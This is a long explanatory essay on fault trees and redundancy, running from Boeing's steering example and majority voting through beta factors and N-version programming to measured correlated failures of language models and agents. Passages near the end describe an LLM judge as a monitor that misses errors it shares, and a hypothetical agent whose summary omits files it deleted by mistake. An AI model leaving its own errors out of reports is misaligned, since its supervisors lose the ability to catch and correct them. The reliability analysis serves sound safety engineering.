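Boeing's guide *Fault Tree for Safety* works through a complete round of design, analysis and redesign for the landing-gear steering of a large imaginary aircraft. The top event was loss of steering during take-off. Boeing took component failure rates from military and airline records and simulated 100 million flight hours. To save computing time, the program made failures more frequent than they really are and corrected for this afterwards. The aircraft lost its steering 0.012 times per 100,000 hours, or about 12 times in total.

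Six of the 37 component faults in the tree accounted for about three-quarters of these cases. Two of the six, jams in the left and right metering valves of the aircraft's steering system, together caused about a quarter of the losses. If either valve jammed, the entire steering system stopped moving, so the second valve gave no protection against jams and was another part that could jam.

Boeing assumed five changes. A cover would keep loose parts out of the pedal linkage, a new mechanism would stop one jammed valve from jamming the rest, and the pilot's linkage, the cable ends and a coordination unit would all become more reliable. With these changes, the rate in a second simulation fell to 0.0043 per 100,000 hours. The valve mechanism contributed most to the reduction, although it did not make either valve less likely to jam.

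The main causes of loss changed here too. A jam in the coordination unit had caused about 5% of the losses in the first design. It was just as frequent in the second, but there it caused 14% of the losses, tying with broken cable ends as the leading cause. Boeing highly doubted that anyone would fix these causes, and suggested studying costs before any expensive change. The aircraft and its repairs were imaginary, so the example cannot prove that the changes would have worked, but Boeing followed a sound order by finding the main causes, changing the design and then running the whole tree again.

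### Either, both, or two of three

A designer who uses two detectors has to decide what the car should do when they disagree. Suppose their errors are independent, and let m be the probability that a detector misses a pedestrian and f the probability that it reports one on a clear stretch of road. If the car brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian, it misses a pedestrian only when both detectors do, with probability m². But it brakes unnecessarily when either gives a false alarm, with probability 1 − (1 − f)², or 2f − f². If the car brakes only when both detectors report a pedestrian, it misses one with probability 2m − m² and brakes unnecessarily with probability f².

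With three detectors, the car can follow the majority. Two misses are then enough for the combined system to miss, so the 2-of-3 gate gives a miss probability of 3m² − 2m³. Two false alarms are also enough to cause a combined false alarm, so the same formula applies to f. The table uses a miss probability of 1% and a false-alarm probability of 0.1% for each detector, with independent errors.

| The car brakes if a pedestrian is reported by | Missed pedestrians | Per 10,000 pedestrians | False braking | Per 10,000 clear stretches |
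|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only detector | m | 100 | f | 10 |
| Either of two | m² | 1 | 2f − f² | 20 |
| Both of two | 2m − m² | 199 | f² | 0.01 |
| Two of three | 3m² − 2m³ | 3 | 3f² − 2f³ | 0.03 |

Using two detectors instead of one reduces one kind of error but roughly doubles the other. Engineers add a third because a majority vote among three reduces both. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* shows the same pattern in a calculation for industrial shutdown controllers. Compared with a single controller, a two-of-three arrangement is about 15 times less likely to miss a real demand and about 15 times less likely to shut the plant down unnecessarily. An either-of-two arrangement misses 48 times fewer demands but causes twice as many false shutdowns. If its two controllers failed independently, it would miss nearly a thousand times fewer demands, so the calculation evidently allows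 for shared causes of failure.

A majority system also keeps working after one part fails, whichever way it fails. If one of three detectors always reports a pedestrian, the car brakes as soon as either of the others reports one. If one never reports a pedestrian, the car brakes only when both of the others do. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes this for controllers whose outputs fail as a short circuit or an open circuit. Either failure removes the system's protection against one kind of error, so the broken part should be repaired soon.

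### Spares that wait

In a standby arrangement, the spare takes over only after the main part fails. NASA describes early computers that kept spare processors and memories unpowered and switched them in after detecting a permanent fault. One was STAR ("self-test-and-repair"), an experimental machine at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A spare that is switched off uses no power and wears less, but the system has to detect the fault before it can use the spare.

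If the main part fails with probability q, the system overlooks the failure with probability u, and the spare fails with probability s, then the probability of losing both is

q × (u + (1 − u) × s)

This leaves out the switch, whose failures would add to u. Suppose q and s are both 0.01. If the system overlooks one failure in ten, the probability that standby fails is about 0.0011, roughly ten times higher than for two parts running side by side. A car has much more trouble noticing that it missed a pedestrian than that a component died. If it overlooks nine misses in ten, the probability is 0.009, so the spare barely helps. Standby therefore protects against a dead camera much better than against a model's wrong output.

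The spare can also break while it waits. If it breaks at a rate λ and engineers test it at intervals of T, the probability that it is broken climbs from zero after each test to about λT just before the next, so the average is about λT/2. A backup radar that breaks once in 20 years and is tested once a year is out of order 2.5% of the time. With a daily self-test, that falls to less than 0.01%. Boeing likewise points out that a failure nobody notices makes a redundant system less safe for as long as the failure lasts.

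If two such parts are tested on the same day, the chance that both are broken is highest shortly before the next test. The average of (λt)² over the interval is (λT)²/3, which is 4/3 times (λT/2)². *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) therefore multiplies the squared term for a pair by 4/3. Multiplying the two parts' average probabilities of being broken would give too low a figure, even if the parts break independently. Testing the parts half an interval apart reduces the factor to 5/6.

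### When a majority vote makes things worse

Three equal parts with a majority vote are better than a single part if 3p² − 2p³ is less than p. Dividing by p and rearranging gives

(1 − 2p) × (1 − p) > 0

which is true only if p is below one half. At 0.1, the vote reduces the failure probability to 0.028. At 0.4, it still helps a little, with 0.352. At 0.6, the majority is usually wrong, and the vote raises the failure probability to 0.648.

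A pedestrian detection model with an average miss rate of 1% can still miss most pedestrians in thick fog. If three models each miss 60% of pedestrians there, independently, a majority vote misses 65%, while a rule that accepts a detection from any one model misses only 22%. The majority vote therefore lowers the average miss rate but raises the miss rate in fog. A designer could let the car use a more cautious rule in fog.

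A part's probability of failure can also rise past one half over time. The course notes *N-Modular Redundancy* compare the average lifetime of a single part that fails at a rate λ with that of a majority system of three such parts. The single part lasts 1/λ on average and the triple only 5/(6λ), because the triple stops when its second part fails. At one failure per 1,000 hours, the triple lasts an average of 833 hours instead of 1,000. Yet on a ten-hour trip, the single part has about a 1% probability of failure, and the triple 0.03%. The notes caution engineers against relying on average lifetime alone. The triple is the better choice for short trips with repairs in between, but not for a long voyage without repairs.

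### The voter can fail too

Something has to count the votes, and if it fails, three good detectors are useless. Lyons and Vanderkulk, in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, included imperfect voting circuits in their analysis of computers with triplicated parts. If the voter fails with probability v, the system fails with a probability of

v + (1 − v) × (3p² − 2p³)

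With p at 0.01 and a perfect voter, the probability of failure is 0.0003. A voter that fails once in a thousand uses raises this to 0.0013 and accounts for about three-quarters of the total. If v reaches 0.0097, the three detectors and their voter are no better than one detector.

A voter works best if it is much simpler than the components it checks. Parhami points out in *New Designs for Voting Networks Based on the Boyer-Moore Majority-Finding Algorithm* that the complexity of a voting circuit grows faster than the number of inputs, so keeping the voter simple gets harder as inputs are added. Learned components make this harder still. Three processors that run the same program should produce identical numbers, so a circuit only has to compare them. But two detectors may report a pedestrian at 31 metres and 33 metres ahead, and the voter must determine whether both reports refer to the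 same person. The National Academies describe a typical autonomous vehicle in which a data-fusion module combines the outputs of several vision components, and note that this module may itself be trained. If it is, its error rate is unlikely to be far below those of the detectors.

In the braking example, the controller would do this job. If combining camera and radar raised the controller's failure probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, the risk of the fully improved car would rise from 3 to about 12 in a million.

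### Backups for a learned component

The easiest backup to add is another output from the same model, such as its reading of the next camera image or an agent's second attempt. This helps only against intermittent errors.

Running several models on the same image helps if they make different mistakes. Training them separately may not ensure this, so it has to be measured. Because the models share the same image, they all fail if mud covers the lens.

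Adding a different kind of sensor avoids the problem of mud, and often that of darkness too. Radar, for example, sends out its own signal, so it does not need daylight. But another sensor costs more than another model because every car needs the hardware, and it has its own weaknesses.

A runtime monitor checks the main component while it works. In Boeing's example, a safety monitor detects a component's failure and prevents the harm, so an accident happens only if both fail. The National Academies want every learned component to have a novelty detector that raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar for the component to process reliably. But they also explain that these detectors can miss unfamiliar inputs, because a network learns to represent only the features it needs for its training task. A new kind of object may be represented like a familiar one if it differs in a way that never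 varied in the training data. A monitor built on the same features may therefore miss inputs that the model gets wrong.

If a monitor caught 90% of the camera model's misses, the original car's accident probability would fall from 2.01 to 1.11 in 10,000. That is almost as good as the radar, provided the car can respond usefully to the alarm.

Usually this means a simple fallback. The National Academies suggest that a car which cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, so that the vision system has a clearer view. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h also shortens the braking distance by almost two-thirds. This fallback works without identifying the object, so it can be much simpler than the model it protects. Engineers still have to check that it is safe wherever the car might use it, since stopping on a motorway can be more dangerous than driving on.

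For a software agent, the best fallback may be a way to undo its actions. If deleted files are kept for 30 days in a store that the agent cannot empty, nobody has to notice the mistake immediately, which avoids the main weakness of standby arrangements. But this doesn't work for a leaked password or a payment that the bank cannot recall.

The last backup is a human supervisor, the driver in the braking example. People can handle situations that no designer foresaw, but they are slow and tend to stop paying attention to a machine that is nearly always right. If the radar made drivers so confident that D doubled, the fully improved car would have 6 accidents per million encounters instead of 3. A person who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day is in the same position, so the analyst should estimate that person's failure probability from their performance late in the day with a long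 queue.

### What redundancy costs

IEC 61511, a standard for safety systems in the process industry, requires a stated rate of false shutdowns, but Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, finds that safety engineers often focus on missed actions and are unfamiliar with this rate. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* describes false activation as a side effect of fail-safe designs, which shut down when it is unclear whether the process is safe, and recommends that engineers also calculate its rate.

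False alarms could cancel the benefit of the car's radar. Suppose the car passes 1,000 clear stretches of road for every pedestrian in its path, and the radar gives a false alarm on one clear stretch in 10,000. Over 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, the radar makes the car brake for nothing about 1,000 times. If one in 1,000 of these leads to a rear-end collision, the radar causes one collision for every pedestrian accident it prevents. The radar may still be worth adding, because a car usually does more harm to a pedestrian than to another car, but the pedestrian tree includes only the benefit. The maker needs the second tree, for braking without cause, before it can decide.

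False alarms from the radar may also annoy drivers into switching the system off. Without automatic braking, the accident probability is 101 in 10,000. If one driver in a hundred switched the system off because of false alarms, the average over all cars would be 2.03 in 10,000, slightly higher than before the maker added the radar.

Extra parts also bring extra connections, which can let one backup disable another, as the jammed valves did in Boeing's aircraft. Suppose the two brake circuits share a valve that can empty both, and it fails once in 100,000 encounters. That is a tenth of the failure rate of a single brake circuit, but it raises the risk of the fully improved car from 3 to 13 in a million, and the valve accounts for three-quarters of the new total. An analyst who sees two brake circuits on a diagram should check whether anything connects them before drawing an AND gate.

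## Why duplicate parts fail together

Two brake circuits can fail together even if no valve or pipe connects them. For example, a mechanic who fills both with the wrong fluid may ruin both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail from one shared cause, at the same time or within a short interval. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

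Stamatelatos and colleagues give examples of four kinds of cause that can make duplicate parts fail together. A flaw in the design or material can weaken every copy of a part. An installer can fit several one-way valves backwards, and nobody notices because nobody tests them afterwards. A maintenance crew can leave several valves in the wrong position. Vibration, moisture, contamination or other harsh conditions can damage all the parts at once.

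Some shared causes already appear in the tree. If two radars draw on one power supply, the analyst can make the loss of that supply a basic event and repeat it under both radars, as with B in the original braking tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues reserve the term common-cause failure for shared causes that the analyst has not drawn explicitly, so that no cause is counted twice. In a cascade, the failure of one part causes the next to fail, as when one jammed valve stopped the whole steering system in Boeing's imaginary aircraft. The wrong brake fluid is a shared cause rather than a cascade, because it damages both circuits directly.

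No program can find common causes from the tree alone, as Ruijters and Stoelinga point out, because they depend on facts outside it. Experts have to go through the cut sets and ask whether one cause could produce all the events in a set. They can then add that cause, X, under an OR gate with each part it affects. For a main part P and a spare S, this gives

(P + X) · (S + X) = X + P · S

So X is a single point of failure for the pair.

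### The beta factor

The beta factor, written β, is the share of a part's failure probability that is due to causes it shares with its backups. If each part fails with probability Q, shared causes account for βQ and the part's own causes for (1 − β)Q. The simplest model treats every shared cause as disabling the whole group. The probability that all n identical parts fail is then approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

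Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three parts that each fail once in a thousand times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion times. If only 1% of failures have a shared cause (a beta factor of 0.01), all three fail together once in 100,000 times, which is 10,000 times as often. Even a beta factor of 0.001 would raise the probability from one in a billion to one in a million.

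Analysts can estimate β from the records of nuclear plants, which have many similar pumps and valves in redundant groups. They read the failure reports, decide which failures had a common cause, and calculate what fraction of all part failures these make up. In an invented example, pumps in pairs failed alone 184 times, and both pumps of a pair failed together 8 times. That makes 200 pump failures, of which 16 were shared, so β is 0.08. (Dividing the 8 occasions by the total of 192 occasions would give 0.04, half the right value.) With only 8 joint failures, the true value could easily lie anywhere between 0.04 and 0.15. Analysts must also judge unclear cases, such as whether to count a joint failure when one pump broke and an inspector found the same crack starting in the other. A plant that has since removed the cause of past joint failures should not use the old figure.

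A new pairing of camera model and radar has no such records, so any beta factor for it is an assumption. Suppose β is 0.1 for both the detectors and the brake circuits of the car with both backups. The formula is meant for identical parts, but the camera model misses 1% of pedestrians and the radar 2%. It makes sense to apply β to the camera model's 0.01, because the two detectors cannot both miss a pedestrian more often than the camera model does. The probability that both miss from a shared cause is then 0.001. Separate causes add 0.009 × 0.019, or about 0.00017. For the brakes, shared causes contribute 0.00001 and separate causes almost nothing.

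| How the accident happens | Accidents per million encounters |
|---|---|
| A shared cause disables both brake circuits | 10.0 |
| A shared cause makes both detectors miss, and the driver does not brake | 10.0 |
| The detectors miss for separate reasons, and the driver does not brake | 1.7 |
| The controller sends no command, and the driver does not brake | 1.0 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The accident probability is therefore about 22.7 per million, compared with 3 per million under independence. The two backups still make the original car about nine times safer, but not 67 times safer as calculated earlier. The priorities for improvement also change. Halving the radar's miss rate would lower the total only to 21.8 per million, while halving both beta factors would lower it to 12.9.

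A third detector would help little. Suppose it also misses 2% of pedestrians, and the car brakes if any of the three reports one. If all misses were independent, the third detector would make missed detections 50 times rarer. But if the same shared causes defeat all three, the probability of a missed detection falls only from 0.00117 to 0.00100, and the car still has 21 accidents per million encounters. More detectors of this kind could never bring the probability below 0.001.

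This conclusion depends on assuming that a shared cause disables every part. More elaborate models, such as the Multiple Greek Letter model, distinguish causes that affect two parts from causes that affect three or more. If half of the causes that defeat both the camera model and the radar left the third detector unharmed, adding that detector would roughly halve missed detections. The maker should therefore find out what makes the first two detectors miss the same people before buying a third.

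### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Two programs can fail together even if their authors never met, though the reason is harder to see than with a shared cause such as the wrong brake fluid. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter picks the majority's answer. The hope was that separate teams would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that this does not follow. They imagined the whole population of programs that different programmers might write for one task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of these programs that fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. Now pick two programs at random, independently of each other. On a given input, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all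 inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program. Its square is the probability an analyst would calculate for both programs failing, assuming independence. The variance of the difficulty is added to this square. Since a variance is never negative, the average pair fails together at least as often as independent programs would, and exactly as often only if all inputs are equally difficult.

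Suppose that 2% of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. Two versions both fail with a probability of 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.5%, which is fifty times the 0.01% expected if failures were independent. Once the first version has failed, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the second has a 50% chance of failing too. Majority voting would not help. On the difficult inputs, the majority is wrong half the time, so the system fails on 1% of inputs regardless of how many versions vote.

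The result describes pairs on average. Two particular programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs, and then they never fail together.

Eckhardt and Lee also tried a milder case, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and no input that makes more than a tenth of the versions fail. Five versions with a majority vote were about a hundred times more reliable than one, but if they had failed independently, they would have been more than 100,000 times more reliable. To get below one failure in a billion, a designer would need 17 versions instead of five.

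The difficulty argument doesn't depend on programmers, so it should apply to trained models too. The camera model, for example, missed far more pedestrians on unlit roads than in daylight. Suppose a second model has the same miss rates in the three conditions of the earlier table, and that within each condition the two miss pedestrians independently. Both then miss the same pedestrian in 5.7 of 10,000 encounters, although multiplying their average miss rates gives only 1. This equals a beta factor of about 0.05. Clothing, rain and parked vans also make some scenes harder than others within each condition, which would raise the figure, though only measurements on real models can show by how much.

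### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their distributions of difficulty because hardly any data existed. Knight and Leveson directly tested the assumption that programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

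Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

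Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, even though the students were a continent apart and could not have copied from one another. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on every one of the same inputs. By chance alone, the two would be expected to share less than one failure. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, overlooked one of the two ways this can happen.

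Advocates of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students, objected strongly. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a development process that explicitly requires diversity and has rules to isolate the teams and control their communication. The critics thought a classroom exercise without such a process had not really tested the method. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

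The critics called the programs poor and their testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than any published for the UCLA experiments. The 200 acceptance tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. The critics also objected that each student had worked alone on a class project, whereas the UCLA programmers had worked in pairs for pay. Knight and Leveson could not see why this would matter, since the UCLA programmers were students too. They added that one of their participants had more than ten years of professional programming experience, yet this person's program shared failures with the program of a student who had none.

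Critics also objected that the task was too small to allow much diversity. The shortest program had 327 lines, while those in a UCLA experiment had at least 1,250. Knight and Leveson replied that both are tiny by industrial standards, and that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to differ. The critics also said that their own studies had found few identical faults. But a voter compares only the programs' answers, and Knight and Leveson had found that quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, could cause failures on the same input. They also said that the UCLA researchers never tested statistically for independence. A NASA study of 20 programs did, using a method close to the critics' own, and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

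The critics had a better point about voting. Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed whenever a majority of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed and a voter could have detected the disagreement. This is reasonable for a system that must keep working, but some systems can stop safely. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. Comparing outputs helps less in pedestrian detection, because two detectors that miss the same person both report an empty road, so they agree.

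The reply is convincing on the main question. Redundant programs are still useful, and Knight and Leveson never said otherwise. Groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates would have correctly expected an improvement but overestimated it by a factor of roughly 40.

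Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people are now experimenting with many versions of a program from one specification. The lower cost removes one of the old objections to N-version programming, but an engineer still has to check whether the versions fail on the same inputs.

### Different methods on purpose

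Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what happens if the designer forces the teams to use different methods. A task that is hard with one method may be easy with another, so each method now has its own difficulty function, θ₁ and θ₂. On a given input, both programs fail with probability θ₁(x) × θ₂(x), and the average over all inputs is

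P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. In the earlier example, if the 2% of inputs on which half of the first method's programs fail are all easy for the second method, and the second method's hard inputs are all easy for the first, then two programs, one from each method, never fail together. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to hardware and confirms that forced diversity can in theory do better than independence.

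If the radar misses 2% of pedestrians whatever the light, the covariance is zero, and multiplying the camera and radar miss rates gives the right answer of 2 in 10,000. Only one of the two miss rates has to be unaffected by the light. If the radar instead misses 2.4% of pedestrians in daylight, perhaps because of clutter in busy streets, and 0.4% at night, its average is still 2%, but both detectors miss the same pedestrian in only 0.8 of 10,000 encounters. Heavy rain that impaired both detectors would push that figure back up.

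Littlewood and Miller show that different design decisions are likely to lead to different failure behaviour, but the theory does not give the size of the covariance for a real pair. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found too little evidence from practice to determine it. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, and no one had reported a catastrophic failure from a software design fault in any of the safety-critical systems built this way. But the published data could not show whether spending the same money differently would have made the systems more reliable.

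Littlewood and colleagues also describe a cheaper kind of diversity, in which the same program runs on slightly different inputs. Ammann and Knight tried this on programs from the 27-version experiment. When a program failed, they reran it with a slightly changed input, and the probability of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

### The driver as a backup

Drivers, like the camera model, find it hard to see people in dark clothes on unlit roads. The two can therefore miss the same pedestrian, even though a human brain has so little in common with a camera model that the driver looks like the most diverse backup in the car. Suppose a driver overlooks 1% of pedestrians overall, and this rate varies between daylight, lit streets and unlit roads as the camera model's does. By the arithmetic used above for two models, the driver would then overlook 5.7% of the pedestrians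 whom the model misses. D applies only to those pedestrians, so its value should be 0.057 instead of 0.01, and the original car has 6.7 accidents in 10,000 encounters instead of 2.

Difficult scenes are not the only problem. A driver whose car has braked correctly a thousand times may stop watching the road. The two failures then no longer need a common cause outside the car, because the good record of the automatic system is itself what weakens its backup. If D rises to 0.3, an assumed value for an inattentive driver, the accident probability of the original car is

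0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0101 ≈ 0.0031

That is 31 in 10,000, about sixteen times the original risk. With both backups and the beta factors of 0.1, the car would have 3.9 accidents in 10,000 encounters, nearly twice as many as the original car with an attentive driver. A maker that adds a second detector and a second brake circuit could lose the entire benefit if its drivers come to trust the car too much.

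D therefore cannot come from studies of people who drive ordinary cars. Testers must let people get used to the automatic system, then measure how often they brake when it fails to detect someone. This is safe only in a simulator or on a test track, where drivers may be more alert than usual because they know someone is watching.

A software agent and its supervisor can also fail together when the supervisor sees only the agent's own summary of its work. If the agent deletes files by mistake and the summary leaves this out, the supervisor is likely to miss the error. Showing the supervisor a list of changed files from a separate program would remove this dependence, but not the supervisor's tendency to approve everything late in the day.

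### Reducing shared causes

Most defences work against one kind of shared cause and do nothing about the others. For the car, they might include the following.

| Shared cause | Defence |
|---|---|
| Flaw in a part's design or material | Use valves of different designs in the two brake circuits |
| Mistake in fitting or servicing | Test each circuit afterwards, and have different people service the two on different days |
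| Heat, water or vibration | Install the parts in separate places, with separate wiring |
| Errors in the training data | Collect and label the data for each detector separately |
| Scenes that are difficult for cameras | Add a sensor that works on a different physical principle |
| Faulty software update | Update one detector first, and the other only after some weeks of normal use |
| Driver who stops watching | Monitor the driver's attention, and make the car slow down if it lapses |

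An analyst who wants to lower β after such a change should be able to name past or likely joint failures that the change would have prevented. Using two suppliers does not help much if both buy the same sensor chip. If the right value is still unclear, Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend varying β to see how much the top event's probability changes, and looking more closely if it changes a lot.

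Testing can remove shared faults too, but it may make the remaining failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but can reduce the diversity between them. If the maker corrects both detectors with the same collection of difficult scenes, each will miss fewer pedestrians, but both may fail on scenes outside that collection.

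Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. (Boeing did use different types of processor, as Airbus had.) Mistakes in the requirements are also the shared cause of failure that diversity does least to prevent. For example, two detectors designed to report only people who are standing or walking would both miss someone who has fallen in the road, however differently the detectors work.

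## How often AI models fail together: the measurements

The beta factor of 0.1 for the camera model and the radar was an assumption. Several experiments have counted how often AI models fail on the same inputs. For two copies of one language model, the beta factor is close to 1, so the second copy adds almost no protection. For two different language models it is lower, but still far above 0.1. Claims about different kinds of sensor rest more on argument than on measurement.

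### Two agents on 18,000 tasks

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a preprint, independent researchers Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran pairs of software agents through 18,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. They fixed their hypotheses before collecting the main data and used an ordinary program rather than another model to mark the answers.

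In each task, the first agent passed its result to the second, and the program marked each agent's work separately. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. The second ran on another copy of Mistral Small, on a smaller Mistral model, or on Google's Gemma 3. Each pairing did 6,000 tasks.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both, if independent | Beta factor |
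|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 0.98 |
| Smaller model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3, another company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 0.89 |

With two copies of one model, at least one agent failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of these, or 90%. The beta factors follow from the counts if shared causes defeat both agents and all other failures are independent. The probability of a shared cause is then

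(P(both fail) − P₁ × P₂) / P(neither fails)

where P₁ and P₂ are the two failure probabilities. For the two copies this gives 0.36. Dividing by 0.372, the failure probability of the more reliable agent, gives 0.98.

Some of these joint failures are cascades, in which the first agent's mistake gives the second a bad input. To rule out cascades, Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested agents that worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. Two copies of one model both failed on 83% of the tasks where at least one failed, and for Mistral Small and Gemma the figure was 64%. If each agent fails on about 39% of tasks, these figures correspond to beta factors of roughly 0.9 and 0.75.

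Changing the model therefore helped, and it did so in all three arrangements of agents that Bhardwaj and colleagues tried. They had also predicted that a model from another company would help more than a different model from the same company, but the data did not support this consistently. In the main experiment, 74% of the failures overlapped with the smaller Mistral model and 79% with Gemma, which looks like the opposite of the prediction. But the smaller model failed alone on 757 tasks, and these failures lower the percentage without making it a better backup. It failed on 97% of the tasks that defeated the first agent. The odds ratio, which allows for different failure rates, was 131 for the smaller Mistral model and 107 for Gemma, a difference that could easily be chance. (For the two copies it was 784.)

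This is weak evidence that the company makes no difference, because the experiment tested only one substitute from the same company and one from another. The substitutes also differed in ability, so we can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better or worse one. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this the most serious threat to their interpretation.

The test conditions may also have been a shared cause of failure. All agents had to answer within 160 tokens, or about 120 words. In a side experiment under the same settings, a model from Meta returned nothing on 1,352 of 2,000 tasks. A limit that cuts off one agent's answer may well cut off its backup's, even if different companies made the two models. The same risk exists outside experiments, because a company that runs two models usually gives both the same instructions, tools and limits.

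With more capable models, failures were rarer but still overlapped. When Grok 4.5 did the first step, it failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, and the second agent failed on all 33. The second agent also failed on 80 others, so the shared failures were 29% of all tasks where at least one agent failed. An analyst who relied on this percentage alone could overrate the second agent as a backup, since it caught none of the first agent's failures. The first agent passed its results to the second, so all 33 shared failures may have been cascades.

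The same dependence can make a calculated failure probability too high or too low. If a job succeeds only when both agents succeed, multiplying the two copies' success rates predicts success on 38% of tasks, but both succeeded on 60%. This estimate errs on the safe side because it overstates the risk of failure. Multiplying is dangerous when one agent is a backup for the other, because it predicts that both fail on 15% of tasks when they actually failed together on 36%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites the experiment as evidence against multiplying the reliabilities of components.

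### When models agree on a wrong answer

A company could run two models and send a case to a person whenever they disagree. When both models are wrong, this catches the failure only if their answers differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models' wrong answers differ. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another.

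On the second leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so two models guessing at random among them would agree a third of the time. On the first leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) had already reported that wrong answers were correlated between models.

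These figures describe only the questions that both models got wrong, not how common such questions are, so they are not beta factors. An analyst needs both the rate at which the models are wrong together and the rate at which they agree when they are. If two models are both wrong on 10% of questions and agree on 60% of those, comparing their answers leaves errors undetected on 6% of all questions.

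Agreement was higher for models from the same company, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more on the second leaderboard, where the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agree on about 74% of their joint errors, compared with 60% for two models of average accuracy. The small company effect is consistent with the result of Bhardwaj and colleagues, who tested three models and could hardly have detected a difference of a few points. Better models will make fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to catch by comparing the models' answers.

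Shared errors also weaken a monitor. Kim and colleagues used one model to judge the others and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. If a company uses such a judge to measure its agent's failure rate, the rate it enters in the fault tree is likely to be too low. If the company also counts the judge as a backup in the same tree, the shared errors lead it to overestimate how many of the agent's mistakes the judge will catch.

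*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had made independent errors and each had been right only 75% of the time, a majority would have been right on 98% of questions.

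All 15 models answered incorrectly on 1.6% of the questions, about a sixth of the best model's errors. This would be an excellent result in a car, which can brake if any one detector reports a pedestrian. It helps much less in law, because somebody would still have to work out which answer is right. A beta factor for "all models fail" can therefore be fairly low even when a majority vote performs badly, so the analyst has to choose the figure that matches the gate in the fault tree.

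### Three models and nine chemicals

Unlike the study of the vote on Colombian law, which used no fault tree, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) first worked out the failure logic of a voting system. It then calculated how often the system should fail and compared this with the observed results. The system reads web pages of the European Chemicals Agency and lists the hazard statements for a substance, such as a warning that it is highly flammable. An answer counts as correct only if the list matches the agency's exactly.

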